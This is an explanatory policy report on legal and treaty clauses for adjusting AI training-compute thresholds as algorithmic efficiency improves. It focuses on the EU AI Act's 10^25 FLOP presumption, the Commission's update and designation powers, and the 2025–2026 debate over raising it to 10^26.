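# Legal and Treaty Provisions for Lowering AI Training-Compute Thresholds as Efficiency Improves

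## What is a training-compute threshold, and why might it need to fall?

A training-compute threshold is an amount of computation, set in a law or draft treaty, above which a rule applies to an AI model. It is measured in the arithmetic operations a developer runs over a body of data to train the model. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, and California's legislature has used 10^26.

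Training-compute thresholds go out of date because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. A kind of model that needed 10^25 operations one year needs fewer the next, and eventually a developer can build it without reaching the threshold. Several of the laws and drafts that use a threshold therefore contain an update clause, which says how the number may or must change after adoption. These clauses differ a great deal, and comparing them requires knowing what the number measures and what reasons there could be to lower or raise it.

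### Training compute, triggers and caps

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. A total of 10^25 FLOP is ten times 10^24 FLOP.

This total is easily confused with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives an example using the NVIDIA A100, a chip common in AI data centres. An A100 can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at full speed, so a developer would need about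 53,000 of them to reach 10^25 operations in one week.

There is less agreement on which training to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first run in which a model learns from most of its data. They found that fine-tuning, the later adjustment of a finished model, usually added only around 1 per cent, and many firms fine-tune the same model. The EU counts both. The case for leaving out later training has weakened since 2024. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning, a separate form of training, has grown in relative importance.

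A training-compute threshold can be a trigger or a cap. A trigger is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin, such as reporting to a regulator or testing for dangerous abilities. The EU and California figures are triggers. A cap is an amount above which nobody may train a model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a regime in which states would prohibit training above a cap, gather AI chips into monitored data centres and verify one another's compliance. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley.

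### Why lawmakers count operations

Operations are harmless in themselves, but lawmakers count them as a rough indicator of risk, which is much harder to measure. More training compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability can bring more risk. Heim and Koessler concede that all three relationships are loose, and they call compute a "very crude proxy". They would use a threshold only as a first filter to select models for evaluation, and would base the required safeguards on the evaluation results.

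The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a legal duty can begin before training does, because a developer about to use tens of thousands of chips calculates the total in advance. A capability test can't be run until there is a model to test. Outsiders can also check the figure, at least in principle, because firms that rent out computing power can see how much a customer uses without seeing the model's design or data. Compute is also expensive, which keeps small developers out of scope. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for the final training run cost about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, assuming a rental price that they call rather optimistic.

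According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), existing regimes rely on figures that developers report themselves, and none of the jurisdictions it examines has set up an independent technical way to verify them.

### What efficiency does to a fixed number

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. Better methods or data improve it, shifting the curve to the left on a graph with training compute along the bottom and capability up the side. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by the research institute Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does substantially better on a standard test of general knowledge than GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, although both took the same amount of compute to train.

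*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes two effects of greater compute efficiency. Developers with modest budgets gain access to capabilities that only the biggest spenders had before, and developers at every budget can build better models for the same money. In the paper's illustration, the largest investor reaches a capability first, and by the time a mid-sized investor reaches it, the largest has developed something substantially better. Regulators worried about that capability therefore have to look at smaller training runs, but they still have to look at the largest runs for risks that are not yet known.

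How fast does this happen? The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February of that year, gives a range of roughly twofold to sixfold a year and takes it from a 2024 study. Suppose the true figure is threefold. The compute needed for a fixed capability, starting from 10^25 FLOP, is then

10^25 ÷ 3^t

where t is the number of years elapsed. From August 2024, the month in which the AI Act entered into force, to December 2026 is 28 months, or 2.33 years. Three to the power 2.33 is about 13, so what took 10^25 FLOP at the start takes about 8 × 10^23 at the end. The same arithmetic also runs the other way. With the methods of December 2026, a developer who stops just short of 10^25 gets a model that would have taken about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in August 2024.

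Researchers disagree about the rate, and the answer in the example depends heavily on it. At twofold a year the answer would be 2 × 10^24, and at sixfold about 1.5 × 10^23, thirteen times less. Epoch AI collected estimates ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its estimate on the least compute any model had used to reach each level of capability, tracked over time.

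A yearly rate may also be the wrong thing to estimate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. Epoch AI reports that, in one of the paper's comparisons, the Transformer (the design behind current language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds at larger scales, which the experiments did not reach, efficiency has risen largely because developers kept building bigger models, and no single yearly divisor would be right for both small and large runs. A clause that requires a regulator to "follow efficiency" leaves the regulator to decide how to measure it.

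### Down for a capability, up for the frontier

Even an agreed rate would not say which way a threshold should move. That depends on why lawmakers chose the number.

The drafters may have chosen 10^25 FLOP because models trained on that much compute in 2024 could do, or might soon do, something dangerous. In that case the target is a fixed capability, and the threshold should fall as that capability takes less compute to reach. Or they may have chosen it because only a few leading developers trained at that scale, and nobody yet understands the newest models. In that case the target is the most advanced models, whichever those are at the time, and the threshold should rise with the compute used to train them. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

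Both policies can start from the same 10^25 FLOP in August 2024:

| Date | Threshold that holds capability fixed (÷3 a year) | Threshold that keeps up with the most advanced models (×5 a year) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| August 2025 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^25 |
| August 2026 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| December 2026 | 8 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^26 |

After 28 months the two thresholds are more than 500 times apart, and the gap grows fifteenfold each year. A threshold fixed at 10^25 serves neither purpose, because it misses capable models that developers trained with less compute and covers models that are no longer close to the most advanced.

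The right-hand column also calls for some caution. The largest known training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A threshold of 4 × 10^26 FLOP would be just below that and cover very little else that is publicly known. Growth rates fitted to several years of data can overshoot in any particular year, and a legal formula based on them would too.

Writers disagree about whether thresholds should rise or fall, usually because they have different targets in mind. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10^26 FLOP as an emerging standard that is meant to rise, so that it affects only a small number of systems. Barnett says the number must come down once developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it. He is writing about a cap, and the fixed-capability reading is hard to avoid for a cap.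 A cap is meant to stop anyone from building a certain kind of model, and that kind of model does not become safer when somebody else builds a larger one.

Whether to lower triggers is less clear, and the number of models they would cover is a reason to raise them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) extrapolates past trends to estimate that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, up from roughly 30 in April 2025. For models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, the median forecast stays at 14 to 16 a year. The underlying database of notable models from 2017 to 2023 omits many smaller ones, so the true count above a fixed threshold may well be higher.

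A falling threshold would cover far more developers. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP costs a little over half a million dollars. Using data from July 2024, Pistillo and colleagues counted over 200 models above 10^23 FLOP, and they judged that a threshold so far below the leading models was unwarranted at the time. If the threshold falls to track a fixed capability, the regulated group will come to include start-ups and university laboratories unless the rules exclude them in some other way.

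### Two ways to move the number

Heim and Koessler distinguish two ways to update a threshold. The law can set a fixed value and have a regulator revise it, or it can set a rule that changes the value automatically. For the second, their examples are a threshold equal to the compute of the largest model at any given time, and one an order of magnitude below that. They would let regulators override even an automatically updated value, since no formula can account for what people will learn about the risks.

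Both of their example rules raise the threshold as training runs grow, so they need only one input, the size of the largest run. An automatic reduction would need a measure of efficiency. The best-known candidate is effective compute, which multiplies the operations a developer used by the gain in efficiency since some base year. Pistillo and colleagues compare it to an adjustment for inflation. A law could set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP "of 2023-level effective compute", and the number of real operations needed to reach it would fall each year. But there is no agreed way to calculate the gain. The result depends on which performance test one picks, and Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using the measure for now. A legislature could avoid the measurement by writing in a fixed yearly cut, but it would then have to choose a rate from the range of estimates above.

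Heim and Koessler give reasons both to lower and to raise a threshold. Improving efficiency is their reason for lowering it, but they treat the rate of improvement as an upper limit on how fast the threshold should fall, because the harm that a given capability can do also changes. If defenders gain more from AI than attackers do, or if institutions get better at coping with misuse, the same capability poses less risk than it did, and the threshold can fall more slowly, stay the same or rise.

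One reason Heim and Koessler give for raising the threshold is better knowledge of which models are dangerous. A cautious legislature without that knowledge sets a low threshold, which should rise if evaluations later show that the models just above it are harmless. Another reason is cheaper hardware. When chips deliver more operations per dollar, a given model is no more dangerous than before, but more developers can afford to cross the threshold, and the burden on them and on the regulator grows. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that raising the threshold for this reason means society accepts more risk.

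They also list efficiency as a possible reason to raise the threshold, since it lets more developers train capable models, and they describe the result as a dilemma. But better algorithms do not make 10^25 operations any cheaper. The burden on small developers grows when a regulator responds to efficiency gains by lowering the threshold into the range those developers can afford, a step they leave implicit. The dilemma is real, but it arises from lowering the threshold and is not a reason to raise one that has stayed the same.

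### Questions to put to an update clause

Two clauses can both allow a threshold to change and still have little else in common. These questions bring out the differences:

- May the number change, or must it? A power to revise leaves the regulator free to do nothing. A duty gives others something to hold the regulator to, though how firmly depends on the wording.
- Who decides? It could be the legislature, a minister, an agency, an expert body or the parties to a treaty. They differ in technical knowledge, in speed and in how exposed they are to lobbying.
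- On what grounds? A clause that mentions only efficiency points down. One that mentions cost, or the number of firms affected, points up. A clause that mentions "technological developments" and no more could support either.
- In which direction? Some powers run both ways. A clause could also permit only increases or only reductions.
- How fast? Heim and Koessler suggested in 2024 that regulators should examine the number at least every couple of months. Fixed dates seem to help: a survey of United States agencies, which Pistillo and colleagues cite, found reviews more likely where the law named a clear interval.
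- Within what limits? There may be a floor, a ceiling, a maximum step, a duty to consult, or a chance for a legislature to object.
- What applies if nobody acts? Where the law states a fixed value, the old number normally stays in force. If the target is a capability and efficiency improves threefold a year, leaving the number alone for twelve months has the same effect as tripling it.

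## What power does the EU AI Act give the Commission to change its threshold?

A single sentence in the AI Act, Article 51(3), requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to change the threshold of 10^25 FLOP when necessary. The Commission must decide for itself when a change is necessary and whether to raise or lower the threshold. A separate article sets the procedure for this and all the Act's similar powers.

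The Commission's consolidated text of the Act, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, so no change had taken effect in the Act's first two years.

### What the Commission must do

The Act has two levels of duty for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Every provider (the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market) has basic duties, such as publishing a summary of the training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

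Under Article 51, a general-purpose AI model is classified as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. A model below that threshold may still have such capabilities, and the provider of a model above it may try to show that the model lacks them.

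Under paragraph 3, the Commission "shall adopt" delegated acts to amend the thresholds and to add benchmarks and other indicators of capability. Delegated acts let the Commission amend non-essential parts of a law unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission is to adopt them "when necessary" for the thresholds to "reflect the state of the art", in light of technological developments "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency".

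"Shall" makes this a duty, but only when a change is necessary, and the Commission judges whether it is. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a Q&A, says the Commission "may" update the threshold, which reflects its discretion to judge necessity. Its later FAQ says it "must adjust this threshold when necessary", which reflects the duty.

Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a member state, the Parliament or the Council to take the Commission to court for failing to act. The claimant would have to show that a change to the threshold had become so plainly necessary that the Commission had no discretion left. Article 51(3) of the AI Act contains no date, formula or measured quantity that would help to prove this. By contrast, the European Commission notes that it must review every year whether the Act's list of high-risk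 uses of AI needs changing. A missed annual review is easier to prove in court than a wrong judgement about the state of the art.

Recital 111 is worded a little more firmly than the article. A recital is a numbered paragraph at the start of an EU law that gives the legislature's reasons. Recitals are not binding on their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles. In Recital 111, lawmakers called 10^25 FLOP an "initial threshold" and wrote that it "should be adjusted over time", without adding "when necessary". They also widened the grounds for adjustment to "technological and industrial changes". They therefore expected the threshold to change. Leaving it unchanged for a decade would be hard to reconcile with the recital, though the Commission might still be complying with the article.

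The clause sets no floor, ceiling or maximum step. EU constitutional law does set an outer limit, because the legislature may delegate only non-essential matters. *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the Commission's executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen, quotes the Court of Justice as saying that the essential rules on a subject must be in the basic legislation. The legislature expressly allowed the Commission to move the threshold, so an ordinary revision should be safe, but a very large one might not be. The Commission's guidelines use 10^23 FLOP as the rough point at which a model counts as general-purpose. If the systemic-risk threshold came down to that level, the Act would presume that almost every general-purpose model was a systemic-risk model, and the distinction between the two levels of duty would largely disappear. A provider could then argue that the Commission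 had rewritten an essential rule.

If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls threefold a year, as in the earlier example, a threshold that started at 10^25 FLOP in August 2024 and fell at the same rate would reach that limit of 10^23 FLOP after 4.2 years, in October 2028.

The power covers "the thresholds listed in paragraphs 1 and 2", but paragraph 1 contains no number. Perhaps the drafters considered "high impact capabilities" a threshold. If the Commission could redefine that phrase, it could change which models the heavier duties are meant for, and the objection about essential rules would be much stronger. Recital 173, which lists the Act's delegated powers, refers to "the threshold" in the singular, alongside benchmarks and indicators. That fits the narrower reading, under which the Commission may change the compute figure and add other measures of capability.

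### Would an update raise the number or lower it?

Article 51(3) names two kinds of progress that support opposite changes to the threshold. Algorithmic improvements suggest lowering it, while Heim and Koessler give cheaper hardware as one reason for raising it. The direction of any change therefore depends largely on what it means for a threshold to "reflect the state of the art".

The obvious meaning of "state of the art" is the level of the best models at the time, and the Act's definitions support this reading. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises as the best models improve. If the presumption threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP, it covers more and more models that do not meet the definition.

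In its 2024 answers, the Commission explained the threshold as a means "to capture the most advanced models", which at that time came from a handful of companies. Elsewhere it says systemic risks come from the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or from others with an equivalent impact. The 2024 answers also allow for "potential societal adaptation to increasingly advanced models", a factor that Heim and Koessler raised too. The EU debate since 2025 has also been about raising the threshold.

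This reading is awkward because a dangerous model may stop counting as a systemic risk once newer models overtake it. A model that was among the best in 2024 and could help somebody cause serious harm can do exactly the same things two years later, but it no longer matches the most advanced models. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, so the danger from the older model may fall outside the definition.

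An argument for lowering the threshold could start from the Act's definition of systemic risk, which refers to actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety and security. None of these harms depends on whether a better model exists elsewhere. Under Recital 111, thresholds should be strong predictors of systemic risk as well as of capability. One could also argue, though it strains the definition, that a capability recorded in the leading models of 2024 still counts, because Article 3(64) attaches no date to the word "recorded". If every capability once recorded in a leading model counted forever, the words "most advanced" would soon do very little to narrow the category.

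A better objection concerns the meaning of "state of the art". Lawmakers also used the phrase in recital 111, where they wrote that according to the state of the art in 2024, training compute was one of the relevant approximations for capability. There it refers to what people know about measuring models, not to how good the models are. If it has the same meaning in Article 51(3), the Commission's task is to keep the thresholds in line with the best available knowledge of which models have high-impact capabilities. That might mean raising the compute threshold, lowering it, or relying less on compute.

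Even so, the argument for raising the number survives. Whatever "state of the art" means, the presumption exists to identify models with high-impact capabilities, and the Act defines those by comparison with the most advanced models. This also explains why the drafters might have mentioned algorithmic improvements without wanting a lower number. Suppose the most advanced model took C operations to train, s years ago, and that efficiency has since improved by a factor of g each year. A developer who wants to match that model today needs roughly

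C ÷ g^s

operations. With C at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, g at 3 and s at one year, the answer is about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. Efficiency has reduced the figure to a third of what the original developer used, and it is still 17 times the present threshold. A Commission that set its number by this method would take algorithmic improvements fully into account and would raise the threshold.

The text therefore supports raising the threshold for as long as the leading models take far more than 10^25 FLOP to train. If developers began to match them with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the same definition would require lowering it. For people worried about a fixed capability, the most important reason to lower the threshold is that last year's dangerous model can now be reproduced with much less compute. The Act only weakly supports lowering it for that reason.

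### How a change becomes law

Under Article 97, the Commission has the power to change the threshold for five years from 1 August 2024. It must report on this power at least nine months before the period ends, by about the start of November 2028. The power then renews automatically for another five years unless the Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the period ends, by about the start of May 2029.

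Before changing the threshold, the Commission must consult experts chosen by each member state, who advise but have no vote. Recital 111 adds that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, should engage with scientists, industry and civil society. Neither provision sets a time limit, and consultation can be slow. Between September 2024 and June 2025, the Commission's Joint Research Centre coordinated a pool of experts on how to classify models. The Commission published six reports from that work, including one on training-compute thresholds (European Commission, 2025).

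Once the Commission adopts a delegated act, it notifies the Parliament and the Council at the same time, and they have three months to object. Either can extend this period by another three months, and an objection from either stops the act. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, including those absent from the vote, and the Council needs a qualified majority. Neither can amend the act, so a Parliament that would accept a threshold of 10^26 FLOP but not 10^27 would have to reject an act setting it at 10^27 and wait for another. If both tell the Commission early that they will not object, the act can enter into force sooner.

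Silence therefore works in favour of whatever the Commission adopts. Before adoption it works in favour of the existing number.

Take a hypothetical reduction to 10^24 FLOP, which the Commission adopts on 1 December 2026 and notifies the same day. A company already sells access in the EU to a model it trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Article 52 gives a provider at most two weeks to notify the Commission after a model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that it will. If the act enters into force on the day after the objection period and contains no transitional rule, the dates are these:

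| Step | No extension | Three-month extension |
|---|---|---|
| Commission adopts the act and notifies the Parliament and the Council | 1 December 2026 | 1 December 2026 |
| Objection period ends | 1 March 2027 | 1 June 2027 |
| Act enters into force | 2 March 2027 | 2 June 2027 |
| Company must have notified its model | 16 March 2027 | 16 June 2027 |

In practice publication would probably add some days, and the Commission could write in a later starting date to give companies time to prepare.

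Notification may come before training because, as Recital 112 notes, developers allocate the computing power in advance. Under the Commission's guidelines, as summarised in the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, providers are expected to estimate the total compute before a large run and to notify if the estimate meets the threshold. In the example, a developer who decides in April 2027 on a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would have two weeks from that decision to notify.

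The first notification comes 15 weeks after adoption, or 28 weeks with the extension. If efficiency triples each year, it improves by a factor of about 1.4 in 15 weeks and 1.8 in 28 weeks. These gains matter, but they are modest beside the thirteenfold gain already estimated for August 2024 to December 2026. Most of the delay in an EU update would come before the formal procedure starts, while the Commission decides whether a change is necessary.

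The Parliament or the Council can also revoke the power at any time. Revocation takes effect the day after the decision is published, or on a later date that the decision names. Existing delegated acts stay in force, which would matter if the Commission ever replaced the fixed number with a formula, such as a yearly reduction. Article 51(3) neither provides for a formula nor rules one out. The Parliament and the Council could object to the formula only when the Commission adopted it. After that, the number would keep changing without further delegated acts, even if either institution revoked the power. Stopping the changes would require new legislation or a new delegated act from the Commission. Either institution might well object to a formula for that reason alone.

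In 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed some of the Act's duties and simplified others, but it did not change the terms or starting date of the Commission's power over the threshold. The consolidated text marks every passage that the Omnibus added or amended, and it marks none in Articles 51 and 52. The Omnibus did amend three paragraphs of Article 97, but only to add two new delegated powers, under Articles 2(13) and 30(2), to the existing lists. None of its 47 recitals, which give the legislature's reasons for the changes, is devoted to the compute threshold. Recital 5 explains the power under Article 2(13), which allows the Commission to limit duties that overlap with EU product-safety law.

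### Reclassifying one model at a time

The Commission can also designate a single model as belonging to the more heavily regulated category without changing the threshold. It can do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts that advises the Commission. Designation has no objection period, so it could in principle happen much faster than a delegated act.

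Annex XIII lists the criteria the Commission must consider. The first are the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the quality or size of the data set, and the training compute, for which the Commission may use cost, time or energy as a guide. It must also consider the kinds of input and output the model handles, including biological sequences, and the model's performance on benchmarks. The benchmark criterion also covers the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use, and the Commission has said in its FAQs that these can be decisive. The remaining criteria concern reach. The Commission counts registered end-users, and under point (f) it presumes a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The Commission can also update these criteria by delegated act under Article 52(4), the AI Act's second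 and less well-known update clause.

As training becomes more efficient, designation would let the Commission bring in only the model that worried it, whereas a general reduction to 10^24 FLOP would bring in every model above that figure, dangerous or not. But designation cannot provide the early warning that the threshold does. Developers above the threshold have to notify the Commission while they are still planning the training run. Those below it have no duty to notify because of compute, so the Commission must first find the model. According to recital 111, people may not understand a model's full capabilities until after its release. If the provider has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone may have a copy by the time the Commission acts.

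The legal test also limits it. Article 51(1)(b) requires capabilities or an impact "equivalent" to high-impact capabilities, which are defined by comparison with the most advanced models. A model that matched a leading 2024 model with less training compute would fail on capabilities if the leading models had since become far more capable. It might still qualify on impact if enough businesses used it. Recital 111 sets a looser test, because it compares the model with those "captured by the set threshold". A model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP that matched one just above 10^25 FLOP would pass. Where the two differ, the article prevails, though a court might use the recital to interpret it.

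A provider that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider has to wait another six months before asking again.

When a model meets the threshold, Article 52(2) lets the provider argue in its notification that the model, "exceptionally", presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof. The Commission's FAQ confirms that the provider may argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the heavier duties end when it informs the provider of its decision. If it disagrees, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a provider that suspends its safety work while waiting for an answer takes a risk.

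Each successful rebuttal would have much the same effect as raising the threshold for that one model. Successful rebuttals would also become routine if the threshold stayed at 10^25 FLOP. Kumar and Manning forecast that only a small share of the models above that level in 2028 will be close to the largest run, so most providers above the threshold could reasonably argue that their model is not among the most advanced. Lawmakers wrote "exceptionally" for a situation in which nearly every model above the threshold was among the most advanced.

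The Commission also has some influence over which computation counts towards the threshold. Recital 111 includes all computation meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission's guidelines on how it applies the Act are not binding, but it bases its enforcement on them. If it revised them to count an activity it had previously left out, some models would cross 10^25 FLOP without a delegated act. Only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so a provider could contest the new method.

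There is no public sign that the Commission has designated a model below the threshold. Article 52(6) requires it to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, subject to trade secrets, but the Commission's page on Article 52 links to no such list. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes a year of receiving information from providers and holding compliance talks, but names no designated model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the press release for the start of enforcement on 2 August 2026, names none either. An unannounced designation is possible, but it would be hard to reconcile with the duty to publish a list. Alerts from outside the Commission have had little time to play a part, because the 60-member scientific panel had only recently met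 for the first time, according to the same press release.

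## Why has the EU debate been about raising the threshold?

So many models now exceed 10^25 FLOP that the heavier duties no longer fall on just a few leading ones. When EU lawmakers agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, four known models were above the threshold. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted 33. France and Germany asked for a higher threshold, and outside experts working for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, recommended 10^26. The Commission has been considering a change since early 2025, but there is no sign that it had made one by December 2026.

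### From DeepSeek to December 2026

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek became famous for an AI app that it said had cost a fraction of what its rivals spent. The first public signs of a review came that spring, when Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Out-Law, the law firm Pinsent Masons' news service, that many models were probably above the threshold. He also said DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. The first point is a reason to raise the threshold and the second a reason to lower it. Out-Law's article, *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, noted that raising it would fit the politics of the moment, because the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had promised to cut red tape on AI.

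By the summer, governments were pressing for an increase. France and Germany wanted to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), a 30 July report for the regulatory news service MLex. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, supported revising the threshold (though not necessarily raising it) and adding a way for providers to rebut the classification. The Act already has a rebuttal procedure, so the experts presumably wanted a fuller one.

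The Commission planned to brief member states' representatives at a meeting of the European AI Board on 18 September 2025. It preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider package of simplifying reforms because it could itself change the number by delegated act. There seems to be no public account of what the Board heard.

As of February 2026, a review of the compute threshold was one of the Commission's priorities for the year, according to an internal note seen by MLex and summarised in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note listed the criteria for systemic risk as "de-prioritised", though it was unclear whether that ruled out adopting anything on them in 2026. Bertuzzi (2026) reported on 9 April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that the Commission still hadn't committed to updating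 the threshold. He expected tens of models to cross it in the coming months.

The simplifying reforms that entered into force on 27 July 2026 left the timetable for the systemic-risk duties unchanged, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. The Commission says it can now fine providers of the most advanced models up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, or have a model withdrawn from the market. Being above the threshold therefore has more serious consequences for a company than it did when France and Germany first complained.

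No delegated act on the threshold had been found by December 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, lists seven implementation dates, none of which is a change to the threshold. The Commission may well be drafting an act, but it could hardly have adopted one without public notice, because it would have had to send it to the Parliament and the Council.

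### How many models are above 10^25 FLOP

To find the 33 models, Epoch AI went through recent releases from the big laboratories, the top of the benchmark leaderboards and the most-downloaded large models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Epoch calculated the training compute where developers had published enough detail. For many of the others, it inferred compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average in Epoch's test on models with known compute. Epoch thought another 22 models were probably below 10^25 FLOP but could not rule out that they were above it. The list ends in mid-2025.

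Only one of the twelve developers of the 33 models is European, the French company Mistral. Epoch estimates that Mistral's two models were trained with 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold of 10^26 would have exempted both from the presumption of systemic risk. It would also have exempted most of the American and Chinese models. Epoch gives figures for 25 of the 33 models, and only two of those are above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at a "speculative" 1.5 × 10^26.

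For later dates the best guide is the forecast by Kumar and Manning. They started from the total computing power available for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year. They assigned 40 per cent of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in the two years after that. They then divided the training share among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest run took about 90 per cent of all training compute. Running this calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions gave a median and a range that should contain the true number nine times out of ten:

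| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The first two columns of figures are running totals. The last column counts only each year's new models, which is partly why it stays flat.

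The ranges contain every actual count from 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak test because Kumar and Manning fitted their method to those years. They left 2024 out of the fit, so it is a better test. The method gave 23 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of that year, and Epoch had found 24, but Kumar and Manning had helped the method by entering the actual size of the year's largest model. The totals also differ from the number of models under the Act, because some models are available only in countries such as China, and companies that substantially modify somebody else's model may take on duties of their own.

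Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reaches similar numbers with a different method. It projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and over 200 by the start of 2030. The agreement is limited evidence that the forecasts are accurate, because both use Epoch's database of notable models, which includes few smaller models. Epoch knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them qualified as notable. As training with 10^25 FLOP becomes common, forecasts based on this database will undercount models by more.

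Epoch concludes that regulators will have to cope with a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time.

### The experts' case for 10^26

The most detailed public argument for a higher threshold comes from Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. Lennart Heim, one of the four authors, also wrote the earlier paper on compute thresholds with Leonie Koessler. The Joint Research Centre released the study in October 2025 and expected it to inform the Commission's work under the Act, but the editors state that the recommendations do not represent the Commission's position.

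Erben and colleagues think the threshold works best as a way to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that tracking a fixed level of capability becomes increasingly hard as algorithms improve. They consider 10^25 FLOP too low for finding the most advanced models because it brings in too many, including earlier generations that "likely do not pose systemic risks". They recommend 10^26, but say 10^25 may be reasonable if the aim is to cover a broader range of models.

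By Kumar and Manning's figures, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would suit this purpose for about a year. Their median forecast is that 7 models will be above it at the end of 2025 and 24 at the end of 2026. Erben and colleagues expect this, and suggest raising the threshold regularly in line with training compute, which grows four- to fivefold a year.

They give three reasons why the threshold will need to change. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while society's adaptation to AI and the limited number of models a regulator can assess are reasons to raise it.

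The capacity argument is weaker than it first appears, because nobody outside the Commission seems to know how many models the AI Office can assess. Erben and colleagues list this among their open questions. They also warn of "hundreds" of models above 10^25 FLOP by 2026, but the projection they rely on ranges from 25 to 2,007. Kumar and Manning's upper estimate for the end of 2026 is 119. The 10^25 threshold almost certainly covers more than 20 models, but it is unclear whether it covers more than the AI Office can handle.

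They give efficiency gains limited weight partly because, on their reading of uncertain evidence, training compute is still growing faster than efficiency. They also object that a lower threshold would cover many old models along with the new, efficient ones. When a capability spreads to models trained with less compute, they want regulators to use other powers first and lower the threshold only as a "last resort".

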